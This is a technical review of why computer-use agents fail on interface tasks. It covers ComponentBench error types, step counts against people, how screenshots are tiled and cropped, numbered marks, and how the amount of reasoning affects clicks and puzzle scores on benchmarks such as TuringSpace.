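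One set of figures in the 2025 version is best ignored. Ji and colleagues divide the failures into four main types and report that the hint reduced errors of these types by 85%, 72%, 45% and 23%. But Gemini's overall failure rate fell only from about 90% to 75%, a reduction of roughly a sixth. If the four types cover most failures, the overall reduction can't be smaller than the reduction for every type.

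### Misunderstanding or imprecise movement

Guan and colleagues sorted ComponentBench's failures in two ways to find out how common each kind of error is. A program classified 8,864 failed traces from five models, using clues such as whether the agent had dragged anything. They also used GPT-5.4 to classify 2,752 failed runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Failure | Sorted by program | Sorted by GPT-5.4 |
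|---|---|---|
| Right control, wrong amount of movement | 20.2% | – |
| Lost a temporary state, such as an open menu or a selection | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Did not commit the change | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Wrong target | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repetition with no clearer cause | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Did not follow the procedure for that control | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Failed to carry out a drag | 4.3% | – |
| Wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
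| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The two columns differ on which failure is the most common, and neither is reliable enough to settle the question. The program starts from a default failure type for each component, so it tends to count a failed slider run as a wrong amount of movement unless the trace indicates another type. GPT-5.4 had no category for that failure and had to put such runs in other categories. The two columns also cover different sets of models.

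Neither scheme has a category for misreading a control's state, so those errors are spread across the other categories. In one trace, GPT-5.4 mini had to rearrange a column of cards to match a reference panel. It mistook the column's current order for the target, concluded that the two already matched, and spent all 20 steps repeating that it had finished. More than half of the failed traces end with the agent repeating an action, but the repetition in this trace was caused by a false belief about the goal.

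Other traces show clear cases of imprecise movement. GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter to 42% on a bar only about 100 pixels wide. It chose the right meter from the start and correctly identified the type of control and the effect of dragging it. It moved the meter from 15% to 28%, but ran out of steps while making smaller and smaller adjustments.

Using the wrong control can be either kind of error. In another trace, GPT-5 mini had to move "Editor" from one list to another but grabbed "Admin", one row above. It later moved Editor but never put Admin back. Grabbing Admin was an aiming error. Leaving it in the wrong list suggests that the agent either didn't notice the extra item or didn't realise that it mattered.

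An agent has misunderstood the interface if it is wrong about a state or an effect and there is evidence of the wrong belief. The labelling guide in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail, counts a failed step as a misread state only if the agent's response, its action or the image shows that it saw something different from what was on the screen. An agent that writes "the image is selected" when a text box is selected has misread the state, but a click in the wrong place isn't enough evidence by itself.

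In *GUI Knowledge Bench*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) marked the relevant control in each screenshot and asked models 3,483 multiple-choice or yes/no questions. For some questions, the models saw where a click was made and had to choose which of several screenshots would follow. They generally knew what individual controls were for but did worse at recognising states, predicting the effects of actions and judging whether a task was complete. Because the models didn't have to hit a target, these errors can't come from inaccurate pointer movement. They are good evidence that agents misunderstand interfaces, although the models only answered questions about clicks and didn't make them or see the results.

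Failing to commit a change is the hardest error to classify. The agent may not know that it has to press Apply, it may have tried to press the button and missed, or it may have run out of steps. *GUITAR* (2026), which diagnoses failures from the sequence of screens in a run, describes agents that fail to notice a change on the screen or wrongly assume that no further action is necessary. Both would be misunderstandings, but an invoices table would also end up unfiltered if the agent had tried to press Apply and missed.

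Sometimes the agent is wrong because its software gave it false information. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to information that didn't match the live page. In one case, a browser tool reported that it had changed a switch when the switch had not moved. The error started with the tool, though a more capable model might have checked the switch.

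### From one control to a whole task

If a task needs five controls and an agent gets each right 80% of the time, its chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Guan and colleagues use this calculation to argue that single controls matter, but note that it assumes errors are independent.

One difficult control can also cause most of a task's failures. On the same assumption, a task with five controls, each with a 91.6% success rate (the average for buttons and other navigation), has a 64% chance of success. Replacing one of them with a two-handled slider, which has a 39.9% success rate, lowers that chance to 28%.

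*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) compared short and long tasks directly. The five models tested completed 67–85% of the simple control tasks but only 9–19% of longer jobs, such as copying data between business applications. The researchers, who work for UiPath, a company that sells automation software, attribute the drop to limits in memory, planning and keeping track of state. They may be right, but accumulated errors on single controls could also produce a large drop, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on each control would complete nine in a row only 13% of the time. Human testers who had never used the applications also did worse on the longer jobs, with success falling from 97.9% to 61.2%, so unfamiliarity probably contributed too.

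Short tests leave out much of what makes longer tasks difficult. ComponentBench's instructions usually tell the agent which control to change and to what value. On a real site, the agent may have to find out that a setting exists, remember a figure from an earlier page, or deal with a pop-up halfway through. Guan and colleagues haven't tested whether their scores predict success on whole tasks. The scores could also be too low for some products, because the harness didn't show the mouse pointer and the GPT models ran without OpenAI's computer-use interface.

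ComponentBench is also lenient because it shows a success banner and ends the attempt as soon as the control reaches the right state. An agent therefore doesn't have to recognise that it has finished. On a real settings page, the same agent could turn the wifi on and then turn it off again.

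## Comparisons of fine and coarse splitting, in steps and in images

Single-control tasks are so short that an agent's extra steps are easy to count. ComponentBench includes a record of what a person did on every task, so Guan and colleagues could check whether agents break tasks into more steps than necessary. They counted the steps agents actually took, whereas o3's five-step account of an icon puzzle was only an estimate of what a human would do.

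### Step counts against people

The human baseline of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds comes from the shorter of one person's two runs at each task. To see whether that person was typical, two more people completed 278 of the tasks. On average, each person took 1.05 times as many actions as the median of the other two. On the tasks they solved, agents took from 1.27 times as many actions as people (GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) to 3.02 times as many (GPT-5 mini), with both figures from pixel control.

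A minority of tasks accounts for much of the extra steps. When agents had the accessibility tree or numbered marks, the median solved task took them the same number of steps as it took the person. At the other extreme, GPT-5 mini under pixel control used at least nine times as many steps as the person in a tenth of the tasks it solved.

With the tree, about 80% of the tasks GPT-5 mini solved took no more steps than the person needed, compared with only about 39% from pixels, even though the tasks it solved from pixels were probably easier. A general tendency to plan in small steps should produce a similar excess in every format, so most of its extra steps look like second and third attempts at a target it had missed.

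Extra steps also explain little of the delay a user would notice. GPT-5.4 mini with numbered marks was the fastest setup, at 14.2 seconds per solved task, but still took 3.7 times as long as the person. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the tree had a slightly lower ratio, 3.6. GPT-5 mini from pixels took 21.5 times as long as the person. Under pixel control, GPT-5.4 mini used only 1.27 times as many actions as people but took 3.9 times as long, so each action took roughly three times as long as a person's.

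In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 longer desktop tasks to see where such time goes. In both, calls to a large model to plan and to review the plan or its result took up at least three quarters of the time. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the prompt includes the history of all earlier steps. A needless step therefore adds more time near the end of a task than at the start.

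### Steps that the harness forces

An agent may take many turns because its harness allows only one action per turn, as ComponentBench's does in the tree, marks and pixel formats. *OSWorld-Human* gives an idea of how much this limit matters. Two graduate students worked out a short human solution for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. They counted the steps twice, once with every action separate and once with actions grouped wherever a person could perform them all from the same view of the screen.

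In spreadsheet tasks, grouping reduced an average of 13.2 separate actions to 4.5 groups. In the Chrome browser, it reduced 5.8 actions only to 4.3 groups, because clicks on web pages so often change what is on the screen. If the harness allows only one action per turn, a spreadsheet agent with a perfect plan would need about three times as many turns as the number of times it needs to look at the screen. The harness's limit causes these extra turns, so they should not be counted as over-segmentation by the model.

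Abhyankar and colleagues' headline result, that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary, is not a plain ratio of steps. It comes from a score that also depends on success:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *r* · (*h*/*a*) × (1 − *f*/*S*)

The sum runs over the *n* tasks. For each task, *r* is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't, *h* is the human step count and *a* is the agent's. The last factor penalizes slow failures, where *f* is the average number of steps spent on failed tasks and *S* is the step limit. The best agent solved 41.4% of the tasks and scored 15.6%, or 9.6% with the grouped human count. Its success rate was 2.7 times the first score and 4.3 times the second.

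Suppose an agent solves 40% of the tasks in exactly the human number of steps and uses half its step limit on the rest. Its score is 20%, and by the same division it takes "twice as many steps as necessary", although it took no extra steps on the tasks it solved.

Cristescu and colleagues report that agents took between 1.4 times (Gemini) and 2.7 times (Claude) as many steps as people on their business-software tasks. The ratio was lower on complex tasks than on simple ones. Claude, for example, took 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 2.1 times as many on complex ones. This doesn't mean that agents plan complex tasks more efficiently, because they completed fewer than a fifth of them, presumably the easier ones, and the human testers, who were new to the applications, probably took some detours.

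The traces in *OSWorld-Human* suggest that many surplus steps are repetitions. GTA1 uses one model to plan and a smaller one to find the coordinates. In a task that involved opening a folder in a code editor, the planner correctly asked for a click on the blue "Open" button, but the smaller model gave the wrong coordinates, and the agent repeated this until it reached the 100-step limit. In another task, making Bing the default search engine, it wasted 72 of its 100 steps in ten separate loops. The researchers found correct plans with wrong coordinates in 23% of GTA1's failures.

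In failed tasks of more than 50 steps, they attribute 66% of the steps to loops of this kind. That figure is less certain, because their program flags a loop when neighbouring steps are alike in at least two respects, such as the wording of the plan, the place clicked or the look of the screen, and doesn't check whether the click missed. It would also flag an agent that repeatedly clicks a button accurately because it wrongly believes the button will open a folder, which is an interface misunderstanding.

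### The opposite error

An agent can also split a task too coarsely. Suppose it plans three actions in one turn on a delivery form: choose the country, click the postcode field and type the postcode. Choosing the country adds a "State" field that moves everything below it down, so the postcode goes into the wrong box. Anthropic's harness stops a batch at the first action that fails, but typing into the wrong box doesn't count as a failure. Abhyankar and colleagues say the main difficulty with grouping actions is that new content can invalidate the rest of the plan.

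Roundtable, which sells software for telling people from bots, reports something similar in *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*. On image-grid CAPTCHAs that replace pictures after a click, agents often moved to submit before they noticed the new pictures. Ding and colleagues also found missed observations among the failures on TuringSpace.

ComponentBench gives a rough idea of how much harm batching does. All six models tested in the Browser Use harness, which allows up to four actions per turn, passed more tasks there than in any other format, so batching can't have done much harm on these short tasks. But Browser Use also gives the agent information from the page's code, and Guan and colleagues ran it only with the four-action limit, so the effect of batching alone is unknown.

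Letting the agents batch actions didn't make them efficient, either. Gemini 3 Flash solved 74.7% of the tasks within the human step count when it had the tree and one action per turn, but only 56.1% in Browser Use, where it could take up to four actions per turn. It solved another 29% there in up to twice the human count, which means one or two extra turns on a typical two-step task. Some of those turns may have been sensible checks on whether the page had changed. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with limits of one, two and four actions per turn, keeping the rest of the harness the same.

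### How a vision encoder divides a screenshot

Evidence about over-segmentation of images is much more indirect. None of the failure types for ComponentBench, TuringSpace or VisGym (another set of interactive visual tasks) covers an agent dividing an image too finely, so their failure counts don't measure how common the problem is. But researchers have measured how changing the division affects accuracy.

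The first split happens before the model starts reasoning, when its vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, cuts the screenshot into small squares called patches. Many models then merge neighbouring patches into visual tokens. In Qwen3-VL, four patches of 16 by 16 pixels make one token covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels becomes about 900 tokens.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGround*, express the size of a target in these units:

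σ = *s* · *k* / 32

Here *s* is the target's shorter side in pixels and *k* is the enlargement. A 16-pixel checkbox at normal size has a σ of 0.5, so it is half a token wide. They found that accuracy climbs steeply up to about three tokens and much more slowly after that. The checkbox would need a sixfold enlargement to reach three tokens. The encoder's squares are therefore too coarse for small controls, which is the reverse of over-segmentation.

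Models find fewer targets when a whole page is made smaller, as expected, though perhaps not for this reason. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on web pages at 70% zoom, and the models found 3 to 8 percentage points fewer of the targets. But shrinking only the text had no significant effect. The researchers think the models had learned where things usually are on a page at a fixed scale.

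Many models also cut the image into larger tiles, for example of 448 by 448 pixels, and encode each tile separately. As *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains, patches in different tiles can't influence one another at this stage, so the encoder processes the two halves of a button on a border as unrelated shapes. The language model receives the tokens from all the tiles and may still put the two halves together. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) contrasts InternVL, which fits an image to a grid of at most twelve tiles, with Qwen's models, which resize the image and encode it whole.

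*MOAT* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models, tests whether cutting images into tiles causes errors. Models counted the pieces in a Mahjong player's hand, first in the original pictures and then in versions shrunk to fit in a single tile. The paper attributes part of the miscounting by some models, especially Gemini, to tiling. Shrinking a picture also removes detail, which should make counting harder, so an improvement is fairly good evidence that the borders between tiles caused errors. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and counting a row of nearly identical pieces is a very hard test.

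In most other experiments, splitting an image has helped or made little difference. *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025) compared split and unsplit images on several sets of questions. Splitting into four raised accuracy on illustrated science questions from 71.3% to 73.5%. On questions about how objects relate to one another, splitting lowered accuracy until the researchers added a view of the whole image, which brought it back to the unsplit level, about 54%. The exception was text scattered across a picture, where every way of splitting did worse than none. Web pages are full of scattered text, but the researchers attribute this result to their simple method of joining the tiles, so a better method might avoid the problem.

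Newer models gain much more when the images are very large. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, asked 601 questions about small details in photographs. They sent either the whole photograph or an overview with four or nine tiles, each overlapping its neighbours by a tenth. The tiles raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. This study tested careful division, since any object small enough to fit in the overlap appears whole in at least one tile, and the overview shows how the parts fit together.

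The gain comes mostly from keeping detail that would be lost when the service shrinks the photograph, and an ordinary browser screenshot loses little that way. Recent Claude models accept images up to 2,576 pixels on the long side, about twice the width of a 1280-pixel window. In a reading test on a 1024 by 768 image, every model could read capital letters of 6 pixels or less at least half the time. A screenshot from a 4K display, however, would shrink by a third.

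### Numbered marks

Set-of-Marks divides the screenshot a second time, with visible numbered boxes. The program that draws the boxes can number both a card and the button inside it, which adds a false candidate, or it can miss the element the agent needs. There can also be many elements to label. *Less is More* (2025) counted an average of 56 per screenshot in one collection of phone screens and 180 in another.

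Guan and colleagues also ran the ComponentBench tasks with marks, and the table sets the results beside the pixel scores given earlier.

| Model | Pixel control | Numbered marks | Change with marks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 73.5% | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | +1.7 |
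| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 74.7% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | −6.8 |

Both losses are too large to be due to the choice of tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that marks add little for a model that already aims well, and that the clutter and having to refer to things by number make it perform worse. If so, GPT-5.4's loss would be an example of harm from too many regions.

The results for different kinds of control suggest another explanation. Averaged over the six models, marks raised the pass rate by 3 to 8 points for menus, dialogs, dates, text editors and simple choices. They lowered it for drag-and-drop controls (from 57.4% to 31.8%), for sliders and similar controls, and for the family that includes movable window splitters. All three groups contain things to drag. Agents using the tree also refer to elements instead of coordinates, yet they did best on drag-and-drop with that format,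 so having to name a target can't be the whole difficulty. Perhaps the marks left the right handle or drop point without a number, which would mean the screenshot had too few regions for the task.

Changing the number of marks on the same page could separate the two explanations, but Guan and colleagues tested only one way of drawing them. *Beyond Binary* (2026), which describes a method for judging an agent's proposed clicks, puts a single red circle on each copy of a screenshot because many marks on one image make it unclear which number belongs to what. The researchers give no measurements to support this choice. Abhyankar and colleagues counted steps with and without marks, but on only one task per application. Adding marks to the tree raised the count from 8 to 17 in Chrome and lowered it from 50 to 10 in a spreadsheet, differences that chance could easily produce.

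*OS-Omni* treats marks as an optional aid whose results belong in a separate column. This seems right because a score obtained with marks depends on both the model and the program that drew them.

### Crops and lost context

Zoom tools crop part of the screenshot and enlarge it, which gives a small target more tokens. But the crop can remove whatever identifies the target. A close view of spreadsheet cell D14 no longer shows the column letter or row number, and the "Edit" buttons in a list all look the same once the names beside them are cropped out.

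Wang, Jing and colleagues measured both effects by giving a model crops centred perfectly on the target, so that a badly placed crop couldn't cause an error. The crops corrected 287 of 787 wrong answers and made 50 right answers wrong. Those 50 are the clearest evidence here that dividing a screenshot too finely can cause an error by itself, though the crops fixed nearly six times as many errors as they caused.

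Different crops also fail on different targets. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test that uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, Qwen3-VL-8B found 63.5% of the targets with a crop of fixed size and 59.6% with a crop fitted to the target's estimated size. At least one of the two crops worked for 68.9% of targets. Only the fitted crop worked for about 5% of all targets, and only the fixed crop for about 9%. AdaGround, the researchers' system, makes both crops, circles each proposed click and has the model check whether the circle is on the right element. For spreadsheet cells, it finds the column and row headers separately and computes where that column and row cross.

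Removing the cropping step from *GUI-Lens* (2026), another system that checks its crops, lowered its accuracy on 300 examples from ScreenSpot-Pro by 10.4, 15.7 and 61.7 points in three configurations. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 10.0%. The paper also shows a run in which the system proposes a crop that omits the target, rejects it, makes the same mistake elsewhere and then returns to a wider view. Without the check, the first bad crop would have made success impossible, because zooming in further cannot recover a target outside the crop.

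Keeping some of the surroundings in a crop doesn't always help. *Zoom in, Click out* (2025) sets a minimum crop size to preserve context, yet in some of its published failures the model picks something more eye-catching even though the target and the useful context are both visible. The researchers think enlarged fragments look too different from the screenshots in the model's training data. They support this with examples but no experiment.

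### Choosing too many tiles

An image-grid CAPTCHA is already divided into squares, and the agent has to decide which ones contain the object. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) includes two such puzzles in CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 short tasks taken mostly from cognitive psychology. One puzzle has a separate picture in each square, while the other has a single picture that extends across the whole grid. The study compared 97 people with 150 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

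People and agents did about equally well on the grids but differed significantly in the order of their clicks, how often they changed direction, and "overselection". The paper's text doesn't give the size or direction of the difference in overselection, so it doesn't establish that agents choose more extra squares than people do.

An extra square isn't necessarily a sign of over-segmentation. An agent that includes the square next to a motorcycle may have drawn the motorcycle's boundary too generously. Roundtable observed that agents' selections on real grids of this kind were nearly always perfect rectangles, and a rectangle around an irregular object takes in empty corners. This boundary error comes from treating the object as one big block.

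Agrawal, one of the researchers, suggests in *Guilty until proven human* that agents treat the grid as nine separate problems where people see one scene, which is closer to over-segmentation. The order of an agent's clicks and the extra squares it selects can't confirm this, because an agent could see the whole scene and still report its squares in rows. A better test would be to show the agent the same picture with and without grid lines and ask it to outline the object each time. If the outline changed with the lines, the grid would be affecting how the agent divides the picture.

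## Experiments on how long the model thinks

Running the same model at different effort settings can show whether long thinking does harm, which step counts can't. Ding and colleagues ran this experiment in November 2026 with their TuringSpace puzzles.

### One model at several effort settings

TuringSpace has five categories of 25 puzzles. In spatial relation puzzles, the player works out, for example, which object lies behind another or what a person in the scene can see. Mental transformation puzzles require the player to imagine an operation that the page never shows, such as folding or rotating a shape. In closed-loop manipulation, the player moves objects and can correct each move after seeing its result. In multi-step planning, the player can't tell from a single result whether they are on track, so they have to think ahead to avoid dead ends. The spatiotemporal puzzles have up to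 16 frames, which the player steps through one at a time.

The agents saw only screenshots, acted by clicking and dragging, and had 50 steps per attempt. Most ran at medium effort, because a person passes a CAPTCHA in about half a minute. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of the puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon solved 57.9%. No other model solved half of them. Kimi K3, the best existing open-weight model, solved 32.0%. People solved 94.1%. Ding and colleagues didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out the same month, so the best current score may be higher.

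They then reran one variant of every puzzle at each effort setting for four of the models. The table shows the three models that improved. Its middle column comes from the main test, which averaged three variants.

| Model | Lowest setting | Medium | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.2% | 74.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.6% | 37.1% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 41.6% | 52.8% |

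Astra's count of solved puzzles rose from 84 to 104, and Sonnet's from 37 to 93. Gains this large are very unlikely to be luck, even with one attempt per puzzle. The fourth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved between 37 and 42 puzzles at every setting, a range that chance could easily produce.

Turning the effort down didn't noticeably help any of the four agents, which suggests that overthinking isn't the main reason they fail these puzzles. Sonnet had been thinking too little at medium effort, since most of its gain came above that setting. At its highest setting, it matched Astra's medium score, although it is 37 points behind in the main ranking. Each developer decides what "medium" means, so a ranking at medium effort partly reflects those decisions.

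### Why the models that think most score lowest

Between models, by contrast, more thinking went with lower scores. Across ten models, Ding and colleagues found a correlation of −0.75 between pass@1 and the logarithm of the thinking tokens used per attempt, and −0.82 with the stricter all-three-variants measure. Astra used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, or roughly 240 words. Kimi K3 used 24,015, about 75 times as many, and solved fewer than half as many puzzles.

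These results are compatible. Changing the effort setting shows how additional thinking affects a given model, while comparing models shows which ones think more. A weak model may write more because it finds the puzzles harder, so a correlation between longer thinking and worse performance across models is weak evidence that thinking causes the failures.

The comparison across models also has several confounds. The models differ in size and training, and a large model may do in one pass what a smaller one has to write out. Kimi K3 has no medium setting and ran at high, so the most extreme point partly reflects a different setting. Because the count covers a whole attempt, an agent that runs for 50 steps accumulates more thinking than one that succeeds in five, even if both think equally long before each action.

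*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks in which several agents can get in one another's way, also found that models using more reasoning tokens did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.70 across ten models. No single model was responsible for this result, since the correlation stayed between −0.58 and −0.78 whichever model was left out. The average number of steps per round ranged only from 10.6 to 19.7, while reasoning per step ranged from 50 to 448 tokens. In this benchmark, the models using more reasoning tokens were mostly reasoning longer before each action, not just taking more actions.

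The same researchers compared low and high effort within each model. High effort helped five of the ten models, made no significant difference to four and harmed one. The two benchmarks use different tasks and mostly different settings, but on both, models that think more tend to be weaker, even though many models improve when they think more.

*OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, found that models that thought more than others in one program generally did so in other programs too (a mean rank correlation of 0.69). The paper describes the amount of thinking as a signature of the model and not a predictor of its success.

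A training experiment shows that written reasoning isn't always necessary. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 worked solutions to freshly generated TuringSpace puzzles. With thinking switched off in both training and testing, its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above Kimi K3's. Before this training, switching thinking on had raised its score only to 2.4%. The trained model had practised the same 125 kinds of puzzle and Kimi K3 presumably hadn't, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better at spatial problems in general.

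### The allocation ratio

Perhaps the strong models think at the right moments. To test this, Ding and colleagues ranked the puzzles by how often the ten models failed them, and for each model compared the hardest quarter with the easiest:

allocation ratio = mean thinking tokens on the hardest quarter / mean thinking tokens on the easiest quarter

The ratio of a model's average token count on hard puzzles to its average on easy ones was 2.3 for Astra, 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 1.9 for Gemini 4 Argon and 1.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. It was at most 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, so these three thought about as long on easy puzzles as on hard ones. The ratio's correlation with pass@1 was 0.82.

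This fits *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, which reports that text models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that strong models succeed by "knowing where to think".

The correlation doesn't establish that conclusion, because the ratio could be a result of success as well as a cause. A strong model finishes an easy puzzle in a few steps, which keeps its token count on easy puzzles low and its ratio high. A weak model may struggle with both easy and hard puzzles and use many tokens on each. The number of tokens per step would show how much of the ratio comes from differences in the number of steps, but the researchers don't report it.

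Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost equally poor ratios at medium effort, but in the effort experiment Sonnet gained 45 points between the lowest and highest settings, while Gemini gained almost nothing. A poor ratio therefore doesn't predict whether more thinking will help. If Sonnet's ratio stayed near 1 at its highest setting, then it reached 74% by thinking longer about everything.

Gemini's line may be flat because the model misreads the picture, not because of allocation. After a misreading, further reasoning can only build on the error. In the failed attempts that Ding and colleagues examined, models mostly used their long reasoning to defend an early mistake.

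### Reasoning before a click

A TuringSpace puzzle requires perception, planning and clicking together. Other experiments test only the clicking, by giving a model one screenshot and one instruction, such as "click the Submit button", and checking whether the point it chooses lies on the target. Once the instruction names the button, there seems to be little left to reason about, and reasoning often makes small models worse at this task.

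In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models of 3 and 7 billion parameters reason before pointing, and sorted the answers by length. Accuracy fell steadily as the answers got longer and was especially low above 250 tokens. Taken alone, this result has the same weakness as the comparison across models, because a model may write more about targets that are hard to find.

Better evidence comes from prompting the same model to answer either directly or after reasoning. The table shows its accuracy after successive improvements to the training, measured on ScreenSpot-v2, a test with 1,272 targets on phones, desktops and web pages.

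| Training | 3B, direct | 3B, reasoning first | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with and without reasoning | 79.4% | 73.8% | 85.6% | 81.4% |
| The same, with extra weight on actions | 81.0% | 76.2% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 83.2% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.3% |

Reasoning lowered the models' scores by 3 to 6 points in the first two rows but not in the last, so generating text before a click doesn't necessarily hurt performance.

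Yang and colleagues trace much of it to ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce every token of an example and every token counts equally. Suppose an example has 210 tokens of reasoning, 60 that describe the action and 10 that give the coordinates. The coordinates then make up less than 4% of what the model is learning to get right, although they alone decide where the click lands. The researchers' version counts each action token twice and each coordinate token four times:

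loss = −[log *p*(reasoning) + 2 log *p*(action) + 4 log *p*(coordinates)] / (*R* + 2*A* + 4*C*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each part of the example, and *R*, *A* and *C* are the numbers of tokens in the three parts. In the same example, the coordinates now have a weight of 40 out of 370, or about 11%. This weighting raised accuracy in both modes but left most of the gap between them. The gap closed only with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and chose an action. It was rewarded when the action matched the recorded one and any click fell inside the right box.

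*GUI-Perturbed*, the study that also tested smaller text and a 70% zoom, gives the clearest examples of how reasoning spoils a click. Wang and colleagues asked a model to click on the "Verizon" image. The model wrote that the image was "located at the bottom of the product details section", then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen. It seems to have followed its own loose description instead of looking for the Verizon image. In another case, the model correctly described "Notifications" as just below one menu entry and above another, but its coordinates didn't match that description, so better reasoning wouldn't have helped.

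The same study shows when reasoning is useful. For each of 390 steps on web pages, Wang and colleagues wrote a direct instruction ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational one ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). They ran the three models from the zoom test on both instructions, with and without reasoning. On average across the two reasoning modes, the models hit 87–93% of the targets with direct instructions but only 35–66% with relational ones.

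Reasoning tended to hurt the models' performance on direct instructions but helped two of the three on relational ones. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 63.3 points lower on relational instructions than on direct ones when it answered immediately, and 48.7 points lower when it reasoned first. The gap may have narrowed partly because its score on direct instructions fell. A relational instruction has intermediate steps that the model can write down (find "Email", look above it, choose the button there), whereas "Submit" requires finding only one thing.

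Reasoning lowered the third model's scores with both kinds of instruction. On relational instructions, the score of this model, GTA1, fell from about 68% to 63%. GTA1 had been trained with reinforcement learning to output only coordinates, and Wang and colleagues gave it a reasoning prompt adapted from another model's. They leave open whether the reinforcement learning or the output format caused the drop. The *GUI-Libra* results suggest it was the format, since its models were also trained with reinforcement learning but practised reasoning before acting, and reasoning didn't make them less accurate at locating targets.

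Removing reasoning altogether also causes problems, because an agent has to decide whether to click, type or scroll. In *UI-AGILE*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One answered directly, one reasoned at any length, and one was rewarded for short reasoning when its task was to point at something but could reason freely about other actions. The reward was highest for 120 to 200 characters and fell to zero below 50 and above 300. A thought as short as "The form is complete and the task asks me to store it, so I should click the blue Save button at the top right of the dialog" would earn the highest reward.

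As the amount of reasoning increased, the model got slightly worse at pointing but better at choosing the next action on a phone. The version that never reasoned was by far the worst at choosing actions. The version with short reasoning pointed better than the one with unlimited reasoning and was about as good at choosing actions. The unlimited version also took 1.7 times as long to train. Lian and colleagues describe the result as a balance between the two skills. The findings are at least evidence that a model can keep most of the benefit of reasoning while writing only a sentence or two before a click.

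Reasoning matters most over whole tasks. Yang and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter model on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks on a working emulator. It completed 25.2% of the tasks when it reasoned and 18.3% when told not to. A version trained and run without reasoning completed 12.2%. These are 29, 21 and 14 tasks out of 115, so the difference between the first two could be luck, but the difference between the first and last probably isn't.

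On single steps taken from recorded web sessions, the same three versions scored 42.7%, 42.5% and 43.4%, so reasoning made little difference. One possible reason is that a recording always shows the page as a competent person left it. On the emulator, an agent has to notice and recover from its own earlier mistakes, so it has more to reason about.

All three studies of pointing used open models from the Qwen family, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In models of this size, improving one skill seems to weaken another. When Yang and colleagues added 20,000 pointing examples to the reinforcement learning of a 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on the high-resolution targets of ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.3% to 61.4%, but its score on the recorded web steps fell from 49.1% to 43.9%. It is still unclear whether reasoning also makes much larger models point less accurately.

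### Agents that reason instead of acting

Before the browser studies, *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,018 traces of agents repairing software through text commands, with no screenshots. It defined overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. For example, a programmer is overthinking if they spend an hour speculating about why a test fails when running it would take ten seconds.

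They described three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps extending its plan and hardly carries any of it out. In "rogue actions", it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In "premature disengagement", it gives up or declares the task finished based on its own predictions. Filling in the delivery form as one batch would be a rogue action, so it counts here as overthinking, although it looks like coarse splitting when we count steps.

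An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each trace without being told whether the repair had worked and scored it from 0 to 10 for overthinking. Models solved fewer problems in traces with higher scores, and reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models. Cuadron and colleagues had four experts score 20 of the traces, and the judge's scores agreed well with theirs.

However, o1 solved 29.1% of the problems at high effort and only 21.0% at low effort. This is the same combination as in TuringSpace, which came more than a year and a half later. The full set cost $1,400 to run at high effort and $400 at low effort. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score achieved most of the benefit for less money, solving 27.3% for $800. Choosing between the two attempts at random would have left the result near 21%, so the score helps identify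 which attempts succeed.

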